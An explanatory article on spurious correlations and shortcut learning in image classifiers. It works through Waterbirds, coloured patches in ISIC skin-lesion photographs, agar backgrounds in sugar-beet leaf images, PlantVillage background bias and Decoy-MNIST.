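# Spurious correlations in image classifiers and why training does not easily remove them

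## What a spurious correlation in image data is

A spurious correlation in image data is a statistical link between an image's label and some feature of the image that the label is not about. Photographs of harmless moles may often show a coloured patch on the skin beside the mole, and photographs of one leaf disease may share a background that pictures of other leaves lack. A program trained on such photographs can give the right label by detecting the patch or the background. It may then fail on a harmless mole without a patch, or on the same disease photographed against a different background.

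The problem has several names, including "Clever Hans" and "shortcut learning". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to have learned to understand human language. Examination showed that he was reading slight changes in the questioner's face, and he could not answer when the face was out of sight. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recounts how machine learning borrowed his name for models that solve a task through an unintended cue. "Shortcut learning" is the more recent term. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used it to group failures that researchers had studied separately as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. It gives the example of rats that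 seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart but were in fact smelling the paint.

### Ordinary training and the test set

An image classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each possible label. A loss function turns that output into a penalty, which is small when the correct label received a high probability and large when it did not. Ordinary training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, searches for the parameters θ that make the average penalty over the n training images as small as possible:

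minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f_θ the classifier and ℓ the loss. The formula has no term for the part of the image that led to the answer. If one model classifies a mole as harmless because of its border, and another does so with equal confidence because of the patch next to it, their loss on that image is the same.

Developers usually check a classifier by splitting their images at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other, called the test set. This detects a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a spurious cue, because a random split puts the cue into both parts in about the same proportion.

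Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network learned to classify them and did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions. At least three rules fit the original images, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Accuracy on a test set drawn from the same source could not show which rule the network had learned.

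The same thing happens with photographs. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the images of ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories, so that each category tended to have its own JPEG compression settings. These settings leave traces that people hardly notice. When the correlation between category and compression was strong, models trained on the altered images did worse on the original test images but better on test images recompressed by the same scheme. A developer who tested only on the recompressed images would have concluded that the models were getting better.

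### A definition in words and in probabilities

The core feature is the feature the label is meant to depend on, such as the lesion or the leaf tissue. A spurious cue is an image feature that predicts the label in the training data even though the label is not meant to depend on it, and that can stop predicting the label in other data. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of classifying habitats from bird photographs, where the water behind the bird would be the core feature and the bird itself the spurious one.

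This differs from statistical usage, in which a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable and can be used to make decent predictions. Bell and Wang analysed 65 machine-learning papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. The other reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it was irrelevant to the task, that it failed on new data, that a human would not use it, or that it did social harm. The definition above rests on the first two.

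In probabilities, let Y be the label and A the value of some attribute of the image. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a work on text classifiers whose notation fits images equally well, start from the condition

P_train(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P_train(Y = y).

Knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label. Taken alone this is too broad, because the shape of a duck's bill satisfies it too. What it leaves out is instability: *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) defines a spurious correlation as a relationship with the label that changes across settings such as time and place. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) makes this precise with a family of distributions, one for each setting D, with z standing for the cue:

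p_D(x, y, z) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | y, z)

Only the middle factor varies with D. In the mole example, a harmless mole with a patch beside it looks the same in every clinic, but clinics differ in how often they put patches beside harmless moles. A predictor fitted to one member of the family may therefore do worse on another member than a guess made without looking at the image.

### The Waterbirds collection

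Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset with a known spurious cue, the background, and a known core feature, the bird. They used the outlines supplied with a set of bird photographs to cut out the birds, then pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, were labeled "waterbird", and all other species were labeled "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear against the matching background and 5% against the other one.

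A group consists of all images that share a label and a cue value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists the size of each group, and its training total of 4,795 and smallest group of 56 match the original paper. The table adds two accuracies for each group. One is for a rule that uses only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. The other is for a ResNet-50, a common image network, that Le, Schlötterer and Seifert trained in the ordinary way for *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023).

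| Group | Training images | Test images | Background-only rule | Network of Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% | 86.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% | 96.5% |

The background-only rule classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95.0%, and gets the other 240 wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show that the rule fails on every image in some groups, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. For the background-only rule it is 0%. A rule that recognised every bird would score 100% on both measures.

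Among training images with a water background, 85% (1,057 of 1,241) show a waterbird, compared with 23% of the training set as a whole. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each kind of bird on each background. As a result, 22% of the test images with water show a waterbird, the same share as in the entire test set, and the background is no help in predicting the bird. The accuracy of the background-only rule drops to 50%, while answering "landbird" every time would give 78%.

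Published average accuracies on Waterbirds depend on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, so the background-only rule would still score 95% on the balanced test images. The network in the table averages 91.2% on the test images without this weighting and about 98.1% with it. Worst-group accuracy is the same either way.

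Real networks fall between the two rules. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training after a single pass through the images, it reached 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, which is very nearly what the background-only rule would give. A similar gap appears in photographs that are not composites. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A network trained on CelebA to recognise blond hair reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

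Sagawa and colleagues could balance their test set because they were making the images themselves. If they had kept the 95-to-5 split, only about 64 test images would have shown a waterbird on land, too few for a reliable estimate. Collections of real photographs usually have too few images of some group, and some collections lack a group entirely.

### In the data, in the features, in the prediction

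A correlation between a cue and the label is a property of the images. It does not by itself imply that a model can detect the cue or that the model's predictions depend on it.

Stojnić and colleagues measured how strongly JPEG compression settings correlate with labels, whether a network detects the settings, and how much it relies on them. For the correlation, they used Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.047 in the thousand-category ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with some 21,000 categories. To test detection, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier to predict the compression settings from its features. To measure reliance, they intervened on the compression and labelled each test image by its nearest neighbours in feature space. They did this first with the images of the correct class compressed like the test image, then with the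 images of the wrong classes compressed like it. The difference in accuracy between the two set-ups shows how much compression affects the prediction.

Artificially strengthening the correlation made the compression settings easier to read from the features and increased their influence on the prediction. In a second experiment, which used camera settings instead, a stronger correlation consistently increased this influence, but the results on how easily the settings could be read were less conclusive.

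Whether a feature can be read from a network's layers is a poor guide to whether the network relies on it. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) examined untrained networks, which have not yet learned to connect any feature with a label. Colour could be read perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. On another set of images, shape and texture could be read with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%.

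A correlation in the data also does not prove that a model relies on it. The clearest evidence comes from text. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence contradicts the other. In those pairs, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. The researchers then removed such surface patterns while keeping the meaning and checked whether the prediction changed. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns they tested, and RoBERTa on six. On a sentiment task, the same procedure found no pattern that the model exploited. A correlation that misleads one model may therefore not affect another, and the only way to find out is to test the model itself.

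### Several rules that fit the same labels

Labels give the right answer for each image but don't specify how a model should reach it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The stars and moons are a clear example, because shape, position or pixel count alone is enough to classify them without error.

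In Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background misclassifies 240 training images, so the training labels provide some evidence against it. But a large network can use the background for most images and memorise the exceptions. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to 60.0% worst-group accuracy on the test set classified every training image correctly, so it had no training errors left to correct. When several solutions fit the training labels, the one a network learns depends largely on which is easier to learn.

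Arbitrary training choices can also change how a model performs on stress tests, which probe it with deliberately changed or selected inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly and altered only choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values. The copies were equally accurate on ordinary held-out data but differed on stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, and work with text and health records.

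They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the cue carries information that the core feature lacks. Their example is surgical ink around a skin lesion. The ink reflects a doctor's suspicion, which may rest on things the photograph does not show, so the most accurate predictor for that collection has to use it. Removing such a cue lowers accuracy on a test set from the same source. When the problem is underspecified instead, a rule based on the core feature would score just as well, so a correction need not lower accuracy on that test set. In practice, it can be hard to know in advance which case applies.

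More images of the same kind will not settle the choice between the spurious cue and the intended feature, because they contain the same correlation. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large collections contain many opportunities for shortcuts. Settling the choice requires information beyond the images and their labels. *Nuisances via Negativa* treats this as a general requirement for robustness to a spurious correlation. The additional information could be, for instance, a record of the cue's value for each training image.

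## Patches in skin-lesion photographs and backgrounds in leaf images

Sagawa and colleagues put the spurious cue into Waterbirds on purpose, but such cues usually get into collections of real photographs by accident, because of who took the pictures and how. Two well-documented examples are a coloured patch in photographs of moles and the background in photographs of diseased leaves. In both, researchers changed the cue in test images to find out how much a network depended on it.

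### Where the coloured patches came from

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public archive of dermoscopic photographs, which are magnified pictures of the skin surface. Dermatologists use such pictures to judge whether a lesion may be cancer, and researchers use the archive to train classifiers for the same task. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses 21,654 images from the archive that have a firm diagnosis, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images, but none of the malignant ones, show a brightly coloured patch on the skin near the lesion.

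For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used the same code to download a slightly different version of the dataset and counted the patches. Patches appeared in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. In this version, 11.5% of all images are malignant, compared with 19.5% of images without a patch and none of those with one.

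The patch is a more one-sided cue than the background in Waterbirds, which helps identify both kinds of bird. A patch is enough to identify nearly half of the benign images, but its absence helps much less in classifying the rest. Labeling every image with a patch "benign" and every other image "malignant" would be right on only 53% of the images, so a network has to learn something about lesions to do well. However, the ISIC collection has no malignant lesion with a patch, so no training image contradicts the rule that a patch means "benign", whereas Waterbirds has at least 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

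Publications disagree about what the patches are. Rieger and colleagues call them band-aids in one passage, and Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts, which photographers include in a picture to correct its colours later. Creswell, Pouplin and Bharath gave the most informative description earlier, in *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders* (2018). They used the archive when it held nearly 14,000 images, of which over 9,000 showed benign lesions of children, and wrote that the children's images contained "colour-coded identifier patches".

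The patches were most likely stickers that identified the mole in the photograph, rather than plasters or calibration charts. Thousands of children with harmless moles would have no reason to wear a plaster beside the mole. A calibration chart would show the same reference colours every time, but the patches vary. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) lists both blue and orange patches among the spurious features for ISIC.

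The children were probably participants in the Study of Nevi in Children, or SONIC ("nevus" is the medical word for a mole). Scope's *Principles for Melanoma Diagnosis Learned From the Study of Nevi in Children* reports that SONIC enrolled pupils aged 11 to 14 from all the schools in Framingham, Massachusetts, and photographed some of their moles until the pupils were 17. Creswell and colleagues don't name the study, so the link is an inference from the matching ages and purpose. Researchers who return to the same moles for years must be able to tell them apart, even as other moles appear and disappear. Between the ages of 11 and 14, 75% of the participants developed new moles and 28% lost at least one.

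If so, the correlation arose when the archive combined two kinds of source. A school study contributed thousands of photographs with stickers in them. All of these showed harmless moles, since melanoma is very rare in children. The other photographs had no stickers and included the cancers. Creswell and colleagues counted 3,419 benign and 1,082 malignant lesions (24% malignant) among the images that did not come from children.

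The patch is then also correlated with the patient's age, and children's moles look different from adults'. In SONIC, 34% of the moles on the backs of 11-year-olds had a globular pattern, made up of small round structures, and 11% had a reticular, or net-like, pattern. Scope reports that among patients in their thirties, 20% of moles on the trunk were globular and 61% were reticular. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that the patched photographs also consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even without the patch.

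Covering the patch leaves these other differences in place, so a network could still recognise a child's photograph by its scale or the pattern of the mole. Doctors also take age into account, but they consider it together with the pattern. Scope warns that a new globular mole is uncommon in an elderly patient, and that one type of melanoma in the elderly has this appearance. A network that had learned from the children's photographs that globular moles are harmless could miss that melanoma.

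Creswell and colleagues considered the children's photographs unsuitable for training without editing, so they located the skin by its colour, cropped each photograph to the largest rectangle of skin, and trained on the result. Rieger and colleagues left the patches in to test a way of making a network ignore them, and their version of the collection became a standard test for such methods.

### Accuracy with and without a patch

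Heo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on these images in the ordinary way, three times with different random seeds. On average, it correctly classified 96.5% of the benign lesions with a patch, 79.6% of the malignant lesions, and only 55.9% of the benign lesions without a patch, misclassifying the other 44.1% as malignant.

An experiment by Rieger and colleagues suggests that the patch accounts for only part of the gap of 41 percentage points between the two benign groups. They took a network that already had general image features and retrained only its final layers. They then measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.93 on all test images and 0.87 on those without patches. A second network,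 trained without any patched images, could not have learned to use the patch as a clue, but its AUC fell almost as far, from 0.93 to 0.88. The patched photographs are apparently easier to classify even without that clue.

Nauta and colleagues separated the two effects by editing the test images. They trained the same type of network in the ordinary way and counted a lesion as malignant if the predicted probability was above 0.4. They removed patches by inpainting, in which a second network fills a region with plausible skin. They also cut patches out of photographs of benign lesions and pasted them into photographs of malignant ones, keeping the 361 images in which the patch did not cover any of the lesion.

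| Test images | Change to the image | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | None | 99.9% |
| Benign, with a patch | Patch replaced by synthetic skin | 78.8% |
| Benign, never had a patch | None | 53.7% |
| Malignant | None | 88.6% |
| Malignant | Patch pasted in | 19.1% |

Benign images with and without a patch differ by 46.2 points here, much as in the experiment by Heo and colleagues. Removing the patch accounts for 21.1 points of this difference. The other 25.1 points remain, so they must come mainly from something else in the photographs. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may occur more often next to clearly benign lesions, as expected if the photographs with patches show schoolchildren's moles. Inpainting may also have left traces of some patches. The researchers had enlarged the marked regions before filling them because the original outlines did not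 always cover the whole patch.

The patch affected more predictions than the count of changed answers shows. When Nauta and colleagues removed it, the predicted probability of cancer rose in 99.7% of the images, by 0.27 on average. For most of these images, the probability had started so close to zero that it stayed below the threshold.

Pasting in a patch had a much larger effect. To check whether the patch's position caused this, the researchers filled the same region with synthetic skin, and the large drop in probability did not occur. Part of the effect may still be a reaction to an unfamiliar object. The researchers had also trained a network on images with the patches painted out, so it could not have learned that a patch means "benign". When they pasted patches in, the share of cancers this network recognised still fell from 83.9% to 51.2%. That is a loss of about 33 points, compared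 with about 70 for the ordinary network, so by this estimate roughly half of the ordinary network's loss comes from the association it learned in training.

A patch could cause a missed cancer only in a clinic that puts such stickers on the skin, which Creswell and colleagues thought unlikely outside the study. False alarms would be less dangerous but more common, because harmless moles are normally photographed without a sticker. *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues, 2025) describes 25,849 dermoscopic photographs from the University Hospital of Modena, none of which has a patch. The number of false alarms also depends on the threshold, which Nauta and colleagues had set below 0.5 to catch more cancers.

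### Surgical ink and rulers

Other objects in skin photographs, such as surgical ink, are associated with malignant lesions rather than benign ones. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues examined how such markings affect a melanoma-recognition network, and Nauta and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the markings can harm the network's performance.

Rieger and colleagues observed that ruler markings occur more often beside malignant lesions. To check their inpainting method, Nauta and colleagues filled random regions of photographs that had no patch, expecting the predictions to change little. In a small number of photographs, the filled region happened to contain ruler markings, and the predicted probability of cancer dropped by 0.2 or more. These few images are only weak evidence that the classifier relies on rulers, but there is a plausible reason it might. A diameter above 6 millimetres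 is a warning sign of melanoma, so doctors are more likely to measure a lesion that already looks suspicious.

Ink and rulers are harder to deal with than the sticker because they may reflect a doctor's suspicion, while the sticker reflects which study a photograph came from. A classifier that ignores ink and rulers can therefore be less accurate, as in the structural failures that D'Amour and colleagues describe.

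*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* also lists hair, dark image corners, white reflections, fingernails and reddened skin as spurious features. A correction that removes only the coloured patch leaves all of these in the images. Heo and colleagues make the same point about the ISIC masks, which mark only the patch.

### Classifying photographs with the lesion hidden

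In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues covered the lesions in photographs with black boxes to test whether networks could classify the images from the surroundings alone. According to Bolelli and colleagues, who challenge the experiment, the AUC for telling melanoma from other lesions was still 0.774, and 0.712 when the boxes covered at least 70% of the picture. Many readers concluded that the ISIC images contain strong biases, since the boxes seemed to leave no information about the lesion.

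Bolelli and colleagues object that the box still reveals how large the lesion is. They tested this without a neural network, using only the fraction of the picture that the lesion occupies as a score for melanoma. The AUC was 0.722 with the lesion's outline, 0.715 with a rectangle around it, and 0.622 with rectangles that covered at least 70% of the picture.

Size therefore explains much of the result, but perhaps not all of it. Bissoto and colleagues' scores are higher by 0.06 for the ordinary boxes and by 0.09 for the large ones. The two groups used different selections of images, so these differences do not reliably measure how much the surrounding skin contributed.

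It is also debatable whether size in the picture is a spurious cue. Diameter is a medical criterion, but dermoscopic photographs are taken at different magnifications, so a lesion that fills the frame is not necessarily large. Bolelli and colleagues suggest that photographers may find it harder to fit a whole malignant lesion into the picture. Still, the relationship held in the photographs from Modena, where the fraction of the picture occupied by the lesion gave an AUC of 0.698. Size in the picture is thus a more stable cue than the sticker, which counts against calling size spurious.

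Experiments with hidden lesions are also limited because they show only that a network can find useful information outside the lesion when it has nothing else to learn from. They don't show that a network trained on complete photographs uses this information. Bolelli and colleagues tested this for lesion size, which alone allows a fair prediction. They rescaled the photographs so that every lesion filled 80% of the picture, then trained and tested an EfficientNet-B3 network on them. The network did equally well without size differences, with an AUC of 0.972 compared with 0.967 on the original photographs.

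They removed other medical criteria in the same way. The AUC was 0.961 with the border of the lesion hidden, 0.956 in greyscale, and 0.945 with each lesion made symmetrical by mirroring one quarter of it. It fell to 0.802 when they reduced the photograph to a black-and-white silhouette of the lesion. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the silhouette network recognised only 6.6% of the melanomas. With a threshold chosen on separate validation images, it recognised 85% of them but correctly classified only 53% of the other lesions.

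Bolelli and colleagues conclude that claims of strong bias in the ISIC images rest on inconsistent experiments, but they do not rule out bias. Their criticism applies to the experiments that hid the lesions. It does not affect the evidence about the patch, because Nauta and colleagues left the lesion visible and changed only the patch.

The same work includes one of the more recent tests of skin-lesion networks on outside photographs. Bolelli and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3 and ResNet-152, two of the networks in the entry that won the 2020 ISIC challenge, on images from the 2019 and 2020 challenges. On the photographs from Modena, the AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.798 for EfficientNet-B3 and from 0.957 to 0.787 for ResNet-152. At a threshold of 0.5, EfficientNet-B3 recognised 72% of the melanomas in the ISIC test images but only 50% of those in the Modena photographs.

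Rulers appear in 7% of the hospital's photographs and ink in 1.9%, so a network that relied on such objects would have lacked them in most images. But the hospital also used different instruments, and lighting, resolution and image quality can all lower accuracy. The drop shows that good results on ISIC images do not fully carry over to the hospital's photographs, but it does not identify the cause. Both networks are older designs, so the result is weak evidence about the newest dermatology systems.

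### Sugar-beet leaves on agar

In the leaf images, the cue was in the laboratory dish. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, wanted to recognise Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal infection that is the most destructive leaf disease of sugar beet. They sprayed plants with spores and took leaves from them 9, 14 and 19 days later. They punched discs two centimetres wide from these leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them on five consecutive days. Discs from untreated plants served as the healthy group.

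The camera took hyperspectral images, which have a value at each pixel for each of many narrow bands of wavelengths, while an ordinary colour photograph has only three, for red, green and blue. The bands ran from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, from the violet end of visible light into the near infrared. The final collection had 2,410 images, 504 of healthy discs and 1,906 of discs from infected plants.

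A convolutional network with standard training reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 99%. It could not have done this by memorizing individual discs, because the researchers had kept all images of each disc in the same set, either training or test. But the result still seemed too good, because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, and some looked just like healthy leaves to the human eye.

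The researchers then made saliency maps, which estimate which pixels the network relied on. For healthy discs, the maps highlighted large areas of leaf. For infected discs, they highlighted the agar even when the leaf had visible spots, so the network had apparently learned to recognise infected leaves by the agar under them.

For this to work, the agar under infected leaf discs had to differ from the agar under healthy ones. Schramowski and colleagues measured the light the agar reflected, averaging 100 pixels for each group, and found that the spectra differed. They do not report why. The fungus or the dying leaf tissue may have released substances into the agar. The infected plants had also spent two days in plastic bags at full humidity after the spraying, so their leaves may have been in a different state when the researchers cut them. The two groups may also have lain on different batches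 of agar.

How widely the cue would work depends on its cause. If the fungus changed the agar, another laboratory using the same method might see the same difference, and the agar would be a kind of symptom. If the batches differed, the correlation would probably disappear with the next batch. The cue is spurious for a farmer in either case, because there is no agar in a field.

Schramowski and colleagues had no photographs of the leaves without agar, so they replaced everything outside the leaf in the test images with a constant value for each wavelength band. When they used the average of the background in the training images, the network's accuracy fell to 81%. When they used the average of the whole training images, leaf included, it fell to 50%, the same as guessing. A network trained not to use the background reached 87% and 82% on the same images, so the leaf still contained enough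 information to classify most of them.

The difference between 81% and 50% shows how much such a measurement depends on what replaces the background. An average of the background alone is still close to real agar, but one that includes the leaf gives the background a spectrum that no training image had there, and the network may have responded to it unpredictably. The experiment shows that the network depended on the agar, but it does not give a single figure for how much.

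Schramowski and colleagues also made ordinary colour images by selecting three wavelengths from the same data. A network trained on these was less accurate, at 89%. They suggest that it was less able to rely on the agar alone, because three wavelengths show less of the difference between the two kinds of agar. The additional wavelengths in the full data contained more information about the disease, but also made the spurious cue easier to detect.

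Heo and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller network and colour images from this collection. When they filled the background with the average pixel value of the training set, the network trained in the ordinary way classified 71.3% of the images correctly, averaged over the two classes. Its accuracy in the worse class was 54.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Eight background pixels in PlantVillage

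PlantVillage, published in 2015, is a much larger collection of leaf photographs. It has 54,305 images in 38 classes, each for a crop with a particular disease or a healthy crop. The photographers picked the leaves, laid them on a grey or black surface, and photographed them outdoors with a single digital camera, in sun or under cloud. Researchers have trained many networks on the collection and often report accuracies above 98%.

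Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, tested how well the background alone predicts an image's class. He reduced every image to eight pixels, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side, so that no diseased part of the leaf remained. He then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, with default settings on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 49.0%, compared with 2.6% for random guessing among the 38 classes.

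The classes differ in size, so always guessing the largest one would score somewhat above 2.6%, but no class makes up anywhere near half of the collection. As a check, Noyan applied the same procedure to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a uniform background. There the eight pixels gave 11.7% accuracy, close to the 10% expected by chance, so the method does not produce high accuracies by itself.

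Unlike water and ducks, the surface under the leaf and the disease have no natural connection. Noyan attributes the result to capture conditions: the lighting, the camera, and the habits of the person taking the pictures. For example, if someone photographed most leaves of one class under cloud and most leaves of another in sunshine, a classifier could often identify the class from the brightness of the grey surface.

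Capture conditions affect the leaf as well as the background, so cutting out the background would not remove the problem. Noyan illustrated this with blur. A random forest given one number per image, its sharpness, was right 11.7% of the time. Accuracy was 10.0% with the sharpness of the leaf alone and 10.8% with that of the background alone. These results are weaker evidence than the eight-pixel result because they are not far above the accuracy possible from unequal class sizes alone. But they suggest that the leaf and the background contain similar traces of the capture conditions.

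This may explain two findings by Mohanty and colleagues in 2016, which Noyan recounts. Their network reached 99% accuracy on PlantVillage but only 31% on photographs from other online sources. When they removed the backgrounds from the PlantVillage images, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. If the background were the only problem, removing it should have mattered more. The network could have relied on capture conditions that were still visible on the leaf, or on real symptoms that look different in other photographs. The fall to 31% is consistent with either explanation.

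Mohanty and colleagues expected that a larger and more varied collection would solve the problem. Noyan replies that more images help only if their variety is spread evenly over the classes, and he cites an extension of PlantVillage to 58 classes as a warning. In that collection, 18 classes contain only field photographs, 28 contain only laboratory photographs, and 12 contain both. The added images introduced a new spurious cue, since a network can narrow down the class by recognising the setting. Noyan recommends that researchers decide before collecting images which conditions could interfere, and then keep them constant or vary them at random.

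The eight-pixel experiment shows what the collection contains, but not what a disease classifier uses. Measuring that requires training a network on complete images and then testing it with the leaf removed. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) did this in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, using 20,638 PlantVillage images of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes. Their network scored 98.97% on the original test images, 96.62% with the background blacked out, and 23.58% with the leaf blacked out.

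Chance is 6.7% for 15 classes, but that comparison makes the background look more useful than it was. A classifier that always named the largest class, which has 3,209 images, would be right about 15.5% of the time. Molhi and colleagues also located the leaf by colour to remove it, and they acknowledge that its outline may have remained visible in the background images. An outline can help identify the crop, and it is information about the leaf rather than the background.

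They calculate (98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.762 and conclude that about 76% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf. The formula does not support this. A network that ignored the background would still get some images right by guessing, so its value would be below 1. Comparing accuracy with and without the leaf also does not separate the leaf's contribution from the background's, because a network can use the background when the leaf is missing and hardly need it when the leaf is there.

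Molhi and colleagues first trained the network in the ordinary way, reaching 99.13% accuracy, and then gave it corrective training on a mixture of original images, leaves on black, and leaves on random backgrounds. They report the results with blacked-out leaves and backgrounds only for the final network, so it is unknown how strongly the ordinarily trained version depended on the background, even though its accuracy on the original test images was almost the same.

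## Decoy-MNIST: digit images with an added false cue

Experiments on photographs of moles and leaves rarely isolate a single cue, so researchers also build datasets with a cue they add themselves. They take images that networks classify well and add a mark that indicates the label in the training images but not in the test images. They then know where the cue is in every image, and can train a second network on the unmarked images to measure the accuracy possible without it.

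*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) describes the main advantage of artificial data as precise control over its properties. The experiments in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately control how well a cue predicts the label and how easily a network can pick it up. Because the researchers define the data, they can also work out the best possible classifier and compare the network with it. When neither the core feature nor the cue is fully reliable, the best classifier uses both to some extent, so only reliance on the cue beyond that counts as a bias.

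Much of this work uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which Noyan checked his eight-pixel experiment. It has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, all greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels.

### A grey square in one corner

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, created Decoy-MNIST to test a way of making networks ignore marked pixels. They added a square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images, the shade of the square depends on the digit y:

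shade = 255 − 25y

Shades run from 0 for black to 255 for white. In the training images, a 3 has a square of shade 255 − 75 = 180, a light grey, and a 7 has one of shade 255 − 175 = 80, a dark grey. In the test images the shade is random, so it doesn't help identify the digit. A 7 may have the light square that every 3 had in training, and Ross and colleagues show a 7 that their network misclassified as a 3 because of its square.

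The network was small, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On plain MNIST it classified 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images correctly. On Decoy-MNIST it reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. The squares made the training images slightly easier to classify but lowered test accuracy by 41 percentage points. Since the digits were the same in both datasets, little else could explain the drop.

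A network that used only the square would score about 10% on the test images, so this one must also have used the shape of the digit. If the random shades come from the same ten values as in training, about one test image in ten has the right shade by chance, and the network must have classified about half of the others correctly. Ross and colleagues suggest that it did better than guessing partly because the digits are not complex and the rule behind the squares is not simple. To use the square, a network must distinguish ten shades of grey in any of four corners.

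Every training image has a square in the shade assigned to its digit, so the training set contains no counterexamples. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a cue perfect if it occurs in only one class and in every image of that class, as each shade does here. A cue is semi-perfect if it occurs in only one class but not in every image of that class, like the patch in the ISIC photographs. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are soft cues, because each background occurs with both kinds of bird.

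A perfect cue can still be easy to correct with some methods. According to the same survey, giving more weight to the groups on which a model does badly cannot repair a network when every image contains a decoy, but methods in which a person marks what the network should ignore handle this case easily. Rieger and colleagues also consider the task relatively simple, because the square never overlaps the digit and always lies in a corner. A developer could remove the square by blackening all four corners of every image, which would erase almost none of the digit.

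### A coloured half

By 2020, several corrections could bring accuracy on the corner version back to 97% or more, so researchers could no longer use it to tell which correction was better. Heo and colleagues therefore made a harder version, inspired by an earlier set of paired images called MNIST-CIFAR. One half of each image shows the digit and the other half is a plain colour, with the sides assigned at random. In the training images the colour reveals the label, but in the test images it is the colour of a different, randomly chosen digit.

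With ordinary training, a network of fully connected layers averaged 15.1% over three runs, and 10.5% on the digit it recognised worst. A small vision transformer, a network that splits an image into pieces and relates them to each other, scored 10.0%.

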